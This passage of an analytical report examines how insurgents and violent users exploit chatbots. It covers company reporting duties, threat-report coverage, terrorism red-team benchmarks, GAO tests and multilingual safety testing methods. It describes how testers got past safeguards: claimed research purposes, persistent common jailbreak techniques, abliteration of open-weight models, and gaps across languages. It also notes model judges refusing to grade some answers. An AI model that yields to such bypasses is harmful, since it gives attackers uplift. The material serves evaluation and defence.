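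A company could instead send such cases to its home government and let that government decide what to pass on. This avoids giving names directly to an abusive local force, but the home government may also be involved in the conflict. The United States bombed Houthi targets in 2024 and 2025, so an American company that reports a weapons cell in northern Yemen to the US government may be giving one side information about the other. Sharing information on the Yemeni cell may have been justified, since its members were building missiles. But Anthropic writes only that it shared the information with "public- and private-sector partners", so readers cannot tell which governments received it or under what conditions.

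The criteria for referrals are also poorly suited to identifying insurgents. OpenAI revised its criteria with mental health and behavioural experts, which makes sense for a troubled individual whose conversations grow more violent. But a member of an ISWAP unit might calmly ask a technical question for a commander he never mentions. The conversation may show no sign of an imminent attack, even if one is days away.

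Neither O'Leary's letter nor Anthropic's report sets out a rule for these situations. A workable rule would have to cover at least who receives the information, whether the company can set conditions on how it is used, and what the company does when there is no safe recipient. In territory held by insurgents, there may usually be no safe recipient.

### Legal duties to report

Companies have made most of these choices under their own policies. In the United States, federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, argues for a similar duty to report serious threats of violence. It concedes that such a law might not have settled the Tumbler Ridge case, where it was unclear whether the threat was credible and imminent. It proposes that an independent panel of experts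 decide hard cases, instead of a company with a commercial interest in the outcome. A panel could include people who know a given region and its languages, although the article discusses threats in general.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that learns of a suspected crime threatening someone's life or safety to promptly inform the authorities of the member state concerned. If the service cannot tell which state that is, it can inform the authorities in its home state or Europol. Legislators wrote the rule for services that store what users post, and how far it applies to private conversations with a chatbot is open to argument. The EU's AI Act separately requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to a regulator, the AI Office in Brussels, but these reports are about the model and do little to stop a particular person.

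Canada has gone furthest in writing rules specifically for chatbots. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), introduced on 10 June 2026, would require chatbot services to identify risks of harm and take measures against some of them. The services would also need crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

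The bill appears to be milder on police referral than the public anger after Tumbler Ridge might suggest. Companies would have to be open about their thresholds for reporting in a crisis, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. This would let the public see a company's threshold but would not set one. A new Digital Safety Commission could add guidance on when to contact the police, according to *New Digital Safety Regime Raises the Bar for Social Media Platforms* by GALA, a network of advertising lawyers. GALA puts the maximum penalty for companies at 20 million Canadian dollars or 5 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

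Critics fear that vague duties backed by large fines will push companies to monitor and report too much. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy … at risk*, a commentary reposted by a Canadian civil liberties group, makes this case, though it gives the maximum penalty as 3 percent of revenue. The worry is reasonable, since a company faces consequences for missing an attacker but seldom for prompting a needless police visit. If companies published their reporting thresholds, outsiders could at least see whether they had started to over-report.

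After the September reports about the attacker's conversations, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. Karadeglija notes that it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law. British Columbia's attorney general asked for changes to the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge*, 2026).

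These three laws and proposals focus on harm to people in the country or bloc that makes them. A fighter in Borno State who plans to attack a Nigerian village is outside that focus, even if he uses an American chatbot through a European server.

### Repairs and sharing between companies

After a ban, a company can use the banned user's conversations to improve its defences. Anthropic reports that it has launched new safety filters for high-yield explosives and weapons development, and builds detectors for the habits of particular groups. It also describes weaknesses in its safeguards. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards did worse when he broke the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. In one Chinese police case, Claude refused at first but complied on a later attempt, and in another it complied across many sessions.

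Anthropic does not report how well the new filters perform or in which languages it tested them. A filter built from the habits of a Yemeni cell that wrote guidance software may not help much with a Nigerian commander who asks a chatbot short questions. Companies update their filters based on the cases they catch, so the updates don't draw on groups that escape notice.

Sharing information between companies could fill some of these gaps, because groups switch between chatbots and each company sees only part of what they do. Much of this sharing seems to happen case by case. In the Kenyan operation, for example, OpenAI noticed users returning after it had acted against them and told Anthropic, which then found activity on its own service. Anthropic also sends other AI companies and social media platforms lists of "indicators", such as web domains, account names and network addresses.

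Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017, and its members share digital fingerprints of known terrorist images and videos. When one company identifies an execution video, the others can recognise copies without watching it. The method works in any language because it compares files rather than their meaning. But it only detects copies of files that someone has already identified, so it can't flag a new question about a faulty weapon. A chatbot company could use the fingerprints to check uploads, which would catch some propaganda work but very little attack planning.

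One proposal is for AI companies to pool their intelligence on terrorist users as well. They would have to share information about people and behaviour, such as payment details, network addresses, patterns of requests and the tactics that got past a filter. This would help against a group like ISWAP, because a company that banned its members could alert the others whose chatbots they used. If one company learned that a nickname belonged to a militia commander, it could also share that local knowledge with the rest.

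Pooling has serious drawbacks too. If one company wrongly listed an aid worker, that person could lose access to every major chatbot at once, with no obvious place to appeal. A network address is weak grounds for listing someone in places where many people share one connection. The pool would also work only at companies that joined and acted on its warnings. Companies could reduce the harm from wrong listings by sharing tactics and technical patterns freely but requiring human review before anyone acts on a shared name.

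### What reaches the public

Companies publish only a selection of what they find. Anthropic writes that its cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. The three threat reports from 2026 contain 46 cases, excluding Anthropic's separate chapter on rival AI companies that copied Claude's abilities. The third report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), contains two.

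| Threat report | Cases | Influence operations | Scams | Armed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 37 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The remaining cases mostly concern surveillance, hacking, state weapons programmes and biology. The Yemeni cell is the only armed group, and it counts as one only if it is treated as part of, or close to, an insurgent movement. A broader definition would add two of the influence operations, both of which used Claude for propaganda. One served the Iranian opposition movement MEK, which the United States listed as a terrorist organisation until 2012, and the other had ties to Wagner.

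Reports from 2025 have a similar focus. The main case studies in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) cover extortion, ransomware and North Koreans who fraudulently obtained remote jobs. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also opens with fake job applicants, and the October edition describes action against hackers.

The low number of cases in company threat reports doesn't show that armed groups rarely use chatbots. Influence operations leave public traces that companies can show in screenshots, while a case about explosives may be too dangerous or legally delicate to describe. Routine action against violent users may never appear in a threat report. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025, and the public learned of it only after the shooting. Weak detection in the languages of conflict zones would also produce a low count, and the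 reports don't contain enough information to distinguish between these explanations.

The companies' replies to Juelich's findings about Boko Haram leave a similar gap. Google gave the most specific reply. Its spokesman, Karl Ryan, told The New York Times that the company's experts had reviewed the research and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". But Juelich collected testimony, so her research could not have given Google the full conversations. Google would have had to find the fighters' accounts in its own records to judge the answers they received, and Ryan did not mention a search in his quoted remarks. His remarks also seem to conflict with a former ISWAP commander's statement that a chatbot gave detailed answers about making a bomb, although the commander may have used a different company's product.

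More generally, AI companies replied that newer models have stronger safeguards and that much of the information has legitimate uses. The point about legitimate uses is fair for some of the examples, since nobody would expect a chatbot to refuse a question about jumping a motorcycle. The claim about stronger safeguards is harder to accept for the whole industry. In the week the study came out, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, concluded that the major companies' safety commitments had mostly weakened over the previous year. It gave failing grades to xAI and DeepSeek, whose chatbots were among those Boko Haram members named.

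Anthropic had heard Juelich's findings before July 2026, but its September report contains no case from Nigeria. The New York Times reported that the methods her interviewees described generally date from 2024 or earlier. Anthropic's report covers accounts it acted against from December 2025 onwards, so it would not include accounts the group had abandoned by then. If members were still using Claude in 2026, Anthropic either did not find them or chose not to publish the case.

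## Tests based on terrorist use cases and how companies answered them

AI companies responded to Juelich's findings that newer models have stronger safeguards. Outsiders can check such claims by posing as attackers and recording what the chatbots do. Three sets of testers have done this with requests modelled on terrorism and mass violence: Tech Against Terrorism, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) with the broadcaster CNN, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. Their tests give a rough baseline for how much protection chatbots offer in English, which is needed to measure how much they lose in Hausa.

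### Direct questions about attacks

Tech Against Terrorism published the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark on 1 July 2026. Its staff listed 151 ways in which terrorists could misuse AI and tested 26 of them on 27 models, 23 of which were open-weight. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) puts the total at almost 2,500 questions, which works out at about 90 per model. All were in English. The testers asked each question once, without jailbreaks, follow-up questions or retries after a refusal.

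The models fully refused 57 percent of the time. In another 15 percent of responses, they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content, which the testers call hedged compliance. Around a third of all responses gave usable uplift. To judge uplift, the testers used an AI agent to run equivalent web searches and gather what a competent person could have found in a similar time, then compared that with the model's answer. This addresses the common objection that the information is already online, but poor searches would make every model look more dangerous.

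The testers also varied the user's stated purpose while keeping the technical content the same. Models complied with 17 percent of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42 percent when the user claimed to be doing research. A user can easily change the stated purpose, and the chatbot cannot check it.

It is reasonable for a chatbot to give some weight to a user's purpose, because real researchers ask about terrorism and refusing them all would block many legitimate requests. But purpose should matter much less when the answer would be working instructions for a weapon. The pilot used only harmful requests, so a model that refused every question would have scored highest. Its scores should be reported alongside a rate of wrongful refusals.

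Refusal rates also varied by subject. Models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security and planning. Former Boko Haram members described using chatbots for such purposes as well as for explosives, so a chatbot's refusal rate on explosives is a poor guide to how often it would refuse their other requests.

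Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, a model from the United Arab Emirates, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked near the bottom, as did two open-weight models whose safeguards other people had removed. With about 90 responses per model, chance alone could move a refusal rate near 50 percent by ten points in either direction, so models close together in the ranking may be in the wrong order.

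Tech Against Terrorism calls its results "a deliberately conservative floor". That is right for persistence, since a user who retries after a refusal will get at least as much help as one who gives up. It is less clear for the 125 use cases the pilot left out, because models might refuse those more or less often than the 26 it covered. The organisation paid for the benchmark itself, which keeps it independent of the AI companies, but it also offers to help developers test their models, so it has some interest in showing that they need testing.

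### Why a refusal rate does not measure severity

A model can refuse more harmful requests than another and still be more dangerous. One that refuses 95 of 100 but answers the other five with complete instructions for a mass-casualty weapon would be much more dangerous than one that refuses only 60 and answers the other 40 with material from an encyclopaedia.

One way to capture the difference is to average severity scores for the responses, say from 0 for a refusal to 10 for complete instructions. If each encyclopaedia answer scores 1, the first model averages 0.5 and the second 0.4. This order is right, but the gap is small, and different scores for the milder answers could reverse it. An average also treats ten slightly harmful answers as equal to one catastrophic answer, which is hard to defend when an attacker needs only one good set of instructions.

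Hedged compliance can also make the reported refusal rate too high. A grader who read only the opening of each response in the pilot could have counted the hedged answers as refusals and reported a rate of 72 percent instead of 57 percent.

Tech Against Terrorism gave more weight to severity in a second, larger run, which it shared with the American broadcaster CBS in October 2026. The organization rated more than 130 models on hundreds of requests, some of which began with the user saying they intended to commit terrorism. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

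Failing a model for a single answer is sensible for severe harm, but it makes the failure rate depend on the length of the test. If responses were independent, a model that gives a complete answer to one mass-casualty request in 200 would have about a 10 percent chance of failing a test with 20 such requests and a 63 percent chance of failing one with 200. A longer test is better at finding rare failures, but it will also fail more models than a shorter test of the same models.

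The overall failure rate also depends on which models were tested. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026), a Pakistani newspaper's version of a Turkish agency report on the CBS story, says that every model in the October run that had been stripped of its safeguards failed. If 30 of 130 models had no safeguards, for example, then about 48 of the other 100 would have failed, which is just under half. "Three in five" is therefore not the chance that a popular chatbot fails. It also isn't comparable to July's "around a third", which was a share of responses rather than models.

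The testers had said they would compare languages in later versions of the benchmark. The Express Tribune gives no results by language for the October run, and without them, testing more models adds nothing to what the pilot showed about protection outside English.

### Hints in place of a stated purpose

Real attackers seldom state their intentions. In late 2025, CCDH, a non-profit that campaigns against online hate, worked with CNN to test whether ten popular chatbots would detect less explicit signs of danger. Researchers posed as users who seemed interested in violence, in scenarios that included school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations, and bombings of synagogues and political parties in the United States and the European Union. They gave hints such as racist remarks, antisemitic ideas and the vocabulary of "incels", an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of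 sexual relationships.

Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Perplexity helped in 100 percent and Meta AI in 97 percent. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in most of their responses, and only Claude consistently discouraged the user, in 76 percent of its responses. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, encouraged the violence in seven cases.

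Much of the help would have been harmless in another conversation. ChatGPT provided campus maps of a high school, which parents and delivery drivers also look for. The answer was wrong because the user had already shown an interest in school violence. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, wrote that the requests "should have prompted an immediate and total refusal". That is persuasive for a user who has just been discussing an attack, but chatbots would have to interpret a whole conversation, which is harder than recognising a forbidden topic.

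Perplexity's 100 percent rate of helpful answers also does not establish that its answers were the most dangerous, because a map and advice on weapons each count as one helpful answer. Security Management does not report a comparison with ordinary search, and a campus map from a chatbot would give an attacker almost no help beyond what a search provides.

Meta's results illustrate how much the test method matters. Its assistant helped in 97 percent of responses in the CCDH test, while one of its open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 97 out of 100 for safety in Tech Against Terrorism's October run. These results don't contradict each other, since the two products may differ in many ways. Refusing someone who openly asks for help with terrorism is also a different skill from noticing what someone has only hinted at.

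Recognising the hints in the CCDH test also takes local knowledge. The hints included incel slang and American political divisions, which are familiar from the English-language internet, but most of the chatbots still helped. A chatbot that misses these hints is unlikely to do better with a slogan known only in Borno State, though none of the three tests included one.

### Investigators who kept trying

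GAO tested what happens when competent people keep trying after a refusal. After consulting experts, its investigators chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the American electrical grid. They used usage statistics to pick the four most popular platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

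All four produced a plan, each in less than 12 hours. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, publicly released on 18 November 2026, describes plans with methods and specific locations. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. Their prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, which declined requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators got past these safeguards with techniques already in common use.

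The investigators ran the experiment only once per platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). All four attempts succeeded, which is striking, but the sample is small. If each attempt had only a 50% chance of success, all four would still succeed one time in sixteen. The public version also omits which platform produced which plan, so readers cannot use it to rank the platforms.

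Whether this counts as a failure depends on what safeguards are supposed to achieve. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, judges them by the outcome and concludes that they failed to prevent the plans. A defender of the companies could reply that the systems detected the danger every time and put real obstacles in the way. On this view, safeguards that can be bypassed are still useful because they deter most people and give others time to notice an attempt.

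The defender also argues that the information was not new, which GAO acknowledges, and that the test stopped at the plan. A real attacker would still have had to buy materials and build something, and in that time the company might have reviewed the conversations and called the police. Because the test was covert and ended with a finished plan, it can't establish whether the company would have done so.

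Despite those points, refusal training and filters failed in the investigators' tests. They are meant to keep such a plan from reaching the user, but the user got it on all four platforms. Account suspension did not prevent this either, and less than 12 hours is very little time for human review. Later enforcement might still have stopped an attack, but that would have been a different safeguard making up for the failure of refusal training and filters.

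GAO found that the platforms combined existing information into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Saving that much time would be uplift even if every fact was old and available in a library. The "weeks or months" estimate is weak, though, because four runs with chatbots cannot show how long the same investigators would have needed with a search engine.

The results also limit what anyone can conclude from single questions. Claude ranked among the safest in both Tech Against Terrorism's pilot and the CCDH test, yet the investigators got a plan from it as well as the others. They were an example of organised users who keep trying, and they presumably worked in English, on American targets.

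### What the companies replied

A company's reply to a test is useful to outsiders if they can check it. The company might state that a specific version of its model now refuses a specific type of request when the user claims to be a researcher, and give the refusal rates before and after the change. Another group could then repeat the test. Companies have good reason to keep the details of a filter secret, since a precise description could help people get around it, but a version number and two percentages would reveal very little.

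None of the published replies to these tests comes close to that. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that they continually test their systems, update their safeguards and use several layers of security. ABC News reports that all four said they had taken steps to improve their models and safeguards since the spring. That may well be true, but to confirm it, an outsider would need to know which changes to look for and which weaknesses the investigators had found on each platform. GAO withheld those details to prevent misuse.

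GAO is better placed to check the companies' assurances. It shared its findings with the companies on request, and it could run the same scenarios again on their current models. A second round of tests would be stronger evidence than any written assurance. For now, the agency's response to the assurances comes from Kevin Walsh, who directs its audits of information technology and cybersecurity and said that "in its current state, this technology can be dangerous".

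OpenAI came closest to announcing a specific change. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI described new limits on what ChatGPT will say about violence and weapons in a post on 30 October 2026, and planned to introduce them over the following weeks. Outsiders can test such limits by sending the same requests before and after the change. However, Bot Mutiny does not present the post as an answer to any of the three tests.

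The replies to Tech Against Terrorism's October results are vaguer. Meta said that its models undergo safety evaluations and that its policies prohibit harmful or illegal uses. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, said that it regularly moderates content that violates its policies, and warned that some of the recommendations could undermine open research. Anyone can at least partly check its claim about moderation by counting what remains on the site. The Express Tribune reports that in late September Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories there that advertised uncensored or unprotected models.

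Tech Against Terrorism's announcement of its July pilot includes no response from developers, and Security Management's coverage of the CCDH findings includes none from any company. Companies publish their own safety figures, such as Anthropic's for Fable 5.1, but they choose the test requests and grade the answers themselves.

### Open-weight models and the limits of company safeguards

In everything they told GAO, the companies assumed that the model runs on their own computers. But anyone can download an open-weight model, run it elsewhere, and change it. One such change, called "abliteration", removes most of the model's ability to refuse.

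In the July pilot, the two models stripped of safeguards complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. In October, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 97 to about 3 after modification. The modified version gave detailed answers to requests about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalisation that the original had refused.

All three layers of protection are then gone, because a person who runs a stripped model at home can also leave out the safety filter and has no account for a company to ban. The developer can't recall the file either.

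Some control can return when users rent computing power. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which has payment records and can cut customers off. Tech Against Terrorism does not want a ban on open models and puts much of its hope in hosting companies and in evaluation before release. It recommends independent safety benchmarks, stronger protection against tampering, and restrictions on distributing modified models. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*, citing Reuters, reports that the US government has been setting up a voluntary programme to test advanced models before release, but that officials told companies it would not cover open-weight models.

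Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models by the end of May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the American public radio station WYSU (2026). Tech Against Terrorism's figure of 29,000 is higher partly because it covers every repository that advertises missing safeguards, whatever the method. Neither figure measures use, and the October study found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot.

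There are practical reasons why armed groups might not have switched to stripped models. Stripping a model can make its answers worse, the largest models need expensive hardware, and Boko Haram's units reportedly got what they wanted from commercial chatbots with paid subscriptions. If the safeguards on those chatbots became much harder to get around, a stripped model would look more attractive. Better safeguards are still worth having, since they would push such a group towards a weaker or less convenient tool, but no company could then see how the group was using it.

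A model that refuses nothing has no gap between its refusal rates in English and Hausa, and the only protection left for Hausa speakers is that its answers may be bad. A small refusal gap is therefore reassuring only when the English refusal rate is high.

### What English tests leave unmeasured

In models that still have their safeguards, the refusal gap between languages also cannot be larger than the English refusal rate. On the pilot's averages, a change of language could lower the refusal rate by up to 80 percentage points for explosives but only about 33 for acquiring firearms, because models refused far fewer firearms requests in English. If later research finds a small gap for firearms in Swahili, the safeguards may be equally poor in both languages.

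The effect of the stated purpose is also unknown outside English. In English, claiming to be a researcher raised compliance by 25 points when the technical content stayed the same. The effect could be larger in a language with few refusals in the model's training data, or smaller if the model fails to recognize the claim. Designers of multilingual tests also have to check that translations preserve the user's stated purpose, because softening it even slightly could produce a difference that looks like an effect of language.

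Fewer refusals in another language may not mean more severe harm either. A model might refuse less often in Kanuri but give vaguer or wrong answers, which would add little uplift. Or it might answer as well as it does in English, and the additional answers would provide real uplift. Telling these cases apart requires someone who can judge the Kanuri answers, because neither an English test nor a Kanuri refusal rate measures their quality.

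Simply translating these tests into other languages would not test a chatbot's local knowledge. The GAO plans concerned American cities and infrastructure, and the CCDH scenarios came from the United States and the European Union. To find out whether a chatbot recognises danger in north-eastern Nigeria, testers would need prompts that name places, militias and commanders there.

Another gap in the testing is longer conversations. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark that the Canadian non-profit is developing with the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against terrorist content online. The benchmark simulates conversations with a risk of radicalisation to violence. Such conversations are closer to how people use chatbots than single questions are.

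Account enforcement is the hardest safeguard to test from outside the company. GAO's investigators learned that their prompts could get an account suspended. If a team sent the same requests in Hausa and kept its accounts, it would need the company's records to find out why.

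## How to test safeguards across languages

To measure how much protection a chatbot loses in another language, testers send it the same harmful requests in English and in that language, then compare the responses. Errors at any step, from the choice of harms to the grading, can exaggerate the gap between languages or hide it.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint exercise that went through all of these steps, with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. The tests were done by February 2025, so the models are old. The participants mainly wanted to develop a shared method,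 and their account is useful because they are frank about what went wrong.

### Choosing the harms and writing the requests

The joint exercise covered privacy, intellectual property, non-violent crime, violent crime and jailbreaking. Its 699 requests came from three existing collections, and only 100 concerned violent crime. A score from 100 requests can easily be off by 8 points in either direction. The exercise has no violent crime score for Farsi because the Canadian testers translated only requests about privacy, intellectual property and non-violent crime.

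An imported list of harms can make safeguards look better than they are, because testers don't check for local harms missing from the list. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) gives the example of IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with seven local categories, including regional separatism, that two widely used Western lists lack. Testers can also start from local rules, as ML-Bench's developers did for 14 languages, according to Lemofouet and colleagues. But where a government has outlawed peaceful opposition, such a test could count helping a dissident as a failure.

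Reusing published requests causes a different problem. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) compared English and Somali using 100 requests from two well-known English collections. The models may have seen the English requests in training, while the Somali versions were almost certainly new to them. Prior exposure would raise the English refusal rate and exaggerate the gap between the languages. Testers can avoid this by writing new requests for both languages.

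A large number of requests can also give false confidence. For *XGUARD*, Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues (2025) produced 3,840 requests about extremist content by combining six variables, such as the type of post, the supposed speaker and the aim. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse its near copies, so the result is less precise than it would be with 3,840 unrelated requests.

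### Translating, localising or starting in the language

Translating English test requests is cheap and lets testers compare each translation with its original. But the translation software may itself be trained to refuse harmful requests. Mustafa and Wu report that ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe material for one Chinese and English benchmark, and sometimes altered what it did translate. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, translated seven English collections into 11 languages. They had to redo 978 failed translations in two of the collections. They also found 274 texts that had passed their format checks but were still in English. Such texts make the gap between English and other languages look too small, because the model is answering an English request.

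Requests that translation makes less harmful are harder to catch. Of the requests that a separate model classed as harmful in English, it classed 6.7 percent as harmless after translation. Part of this was the model's own error, since it matched the original labels on only 88.7 percent of the English requests. A chatbot does nothing wrong by answering a question that translation has made harmless, but a test that counts refusals will record a failure and overstate the gap between languages. If the test instead grades the harm in the answer, it will record a success and understate the gap.

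In the joint exercise, translators had to leave personal names in English, and technical terms too unless they were sure of an official translation. In Farsi this produced sentences in two scripts that run in opposite directions. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that such mixtures make a test less effective. The Canadian team also translated into formal Farsi, although people may write to a chatbot informally. IndoSafety found many more unsafe answers in colloquial Indonesian than in formal Indonesian, so formal translations probably make safeguards look stronger than they are.

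A harmful request can become harmless when it is translated, even if the translation is accurate. The Cantonese grader applied Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's poems are out of copyright, so a request about copying *The Waste Land* no longer tested safeguards.

A localised prompt changes the setting as well as the language, and testers have to vary the two separately to learn which one matters. Lee, Maurya and colleagues did this in *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) with 670 requests that mention particular places, people or institutions. Each request has four versions, one for each combination of language (English or Korean) and setting (American or South Korean). Comparing versions that differ only in language or only in setting isolates the effect of each. A Hausa test would need the same four combinations, with American and Nigerian settings. Without the English version set in Nigeria, testers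 could not tell whether a chatbot failed on a Hausa request set there because of the language or because it did not recognise the place.

Lee and colleagues found harm scores about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, the opposite of the usual result. Many of their requests contained jailbreaks that testers had refined in English against American models, and translation seems to have weakened them. When the team removed the jailbreaks, the average difference shrank to about 1 point, and the five open-weight models complied more often in Korean, by 6 points on average. Translated jailbreaks can therefore hide a gap that plain requests would reveal. They also differ from the jailbreaks an organised user would write, because that user would refine them in whichever language worked best.

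Native speakers can write requests with slang and local references that a translator would never think of, but this costs more than translation. One project paid between 19 and 54 dollars an hour for people to adapt its material, and AfriHate, a hate-speech collection in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions. The sample can also be skewed, as when about two-thirds of the contributors to an Arabic benchmark came from Egypt. Because native requests have no English version, testers must translate them into English before they can calculate a refusal gap, and any awkward wording from the translation is then in the English requests.

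### Running the requests

A chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days. The Singapore team ran the English requests three times and the Japanese ones twice, found the results consistent enough, and used a single run for the published figures. A single run is adequate for an average, but it cannot show whether safeguards fail on the same few requests every time or on every request now and then. A user can get past a refusal by repeating the question only in the second case. Testers should send each request several times and report how many get past the safeguards at least once.

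Tests that stop after one question also make safeguards look stronger than they are. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models became much more vulnerable as conversations grew longer, and single-question tests in English substantially understated this vulnerability. Follow-up questions need fixed rules, because a tester who is fluent in English but struggles in Hausa will push harder in English and hide part of the gap between the safeguards in the two languages.

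Technical settings, such as a limit on answer length, can bias a comparison between languages. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Dahir limited each answer to 512 of them. By Dahir's measurements, that is enough for about 470 words of English but only 200 to 230 of Somali. A Somali answer cut off before the harmful details will look safer than the full answer would have.

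Models do not always reply in the language of the question. In one part of the Japanese test, 62 percent of the answers were in English, and one model answered half of the Cantonese requests entirely in English. Excluding harmful English answers as language failures would understate the danger, because they are just as useful to an armed group with someone who reads English.

### Grading the answers

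Testers need more labels than "refused" and "complied". Dahir added "unclear" for answers that were incoherent, off-topic or in an unrelated language, and for three of the four models most Somali answers fell into that group. Counting them as harmful would exaggerate the danger, and counting them as refusals would hide that the model had not refused. A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. In the French part of the joint exercise, a model garbled a coded question that it was supposed to leave alone, and got an acceptable mark because it had failed to understand the request.

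Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so testers often use a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. In the joint exercise, the judge and the human graders disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. The judge marked many of these as acceptable, so its grades understated the harm.

The judge also missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of a response, which overstates the refusal gap. Farsi refusals often began with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt "no" can seem impolite. In Swahili, the judge tended to count more refusals than the Kenyan graders did, so no single correction would work for every language. Names or wording could also affect its judgments. It flagged a Farsi ballad about a gunslinger with an Afghan name for endorsing illegal weapons, but not the English version, whose hero was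 called Caleb.

Some judges refuse to grade certain answers. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate judge that Lee and colleagues compared, but because of refusals it graded only 77.4 percent of the items. Testers who drop the ungraded items may lose some of the most harmful answers. Dahir's judge refused to grade 34 of 800 answers, 22 of them in Somali, and Dahir graded those by hand.

Testers should also avoid using a judge related to a model under test. In the *XGUARD* study, Llama 3 helped detect extremist content and also ranked as the safest of the six models, with an attack success rate of 3.2 percent, compared with 57.7 percent for the next best. The model may really have been that cautious, but an unrelated judge would have made the result more convincing.

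### Measuring agreement between judges

The simplest check on a model judge is to count how often it agrees with a person. That can be misleading when harmful answers are rare, because a judge that approves everything will be right most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

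A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The Japanese team published enough detail to work through an example. These are the grades for one model's answers to 400 requests:

| | Human: unacceptable | Human: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: unacceptable | 41 | 0 |
| Judge: acceptable | 40 | 319 |

The human grader and the judge agreed on 360 of the 400 answers, or 90 percent. The human grader accepted 79.75 percent and the judge 89.75 percent, so by chance both would accept 71.6 percent and both would reject 2.1 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 73.7 percent, and kappa is about 0.62. Agreement was higher for the other model, at 95 percent, but kappa was only about 0.52. The judge missed 19 of that model's 30 unacceptable answers.

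The judge's errors matter more than either kappa suggests. For the first model, it found 41 of the 81 unacceptable answers, so a test without human graders would have reported about half the true rate of harm. It also counted 67 refusals where the human counted 152, so it made the model look both less harmful and less likely to refuse than it was. These figures may still understate the judge's errors, because the Japanese graders could see its verdicts before giving their own.

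A kappa from one study does not carry over to another, since it depends on the labels and on how hard the cases are. *IndicSafe* (2026), a South Asian benchmark with four labels, reports a kappa of 0.64 between GPT-4o and 18 bilingual graders. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports 0.81 to 0.84 in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi with two labels, safe and unsafe. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) summarises a study of Indian languages in which a related measure averaged 0.49 when judges chose the better of two answers and 0.31 when they scored one answer directly. Dahir got a perfect 1.00 on 74 answers but warns against reading much into it. Most of the answers were obvious cases, and the same person had translated the requests and checked the grades.

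### What the joint exercise found

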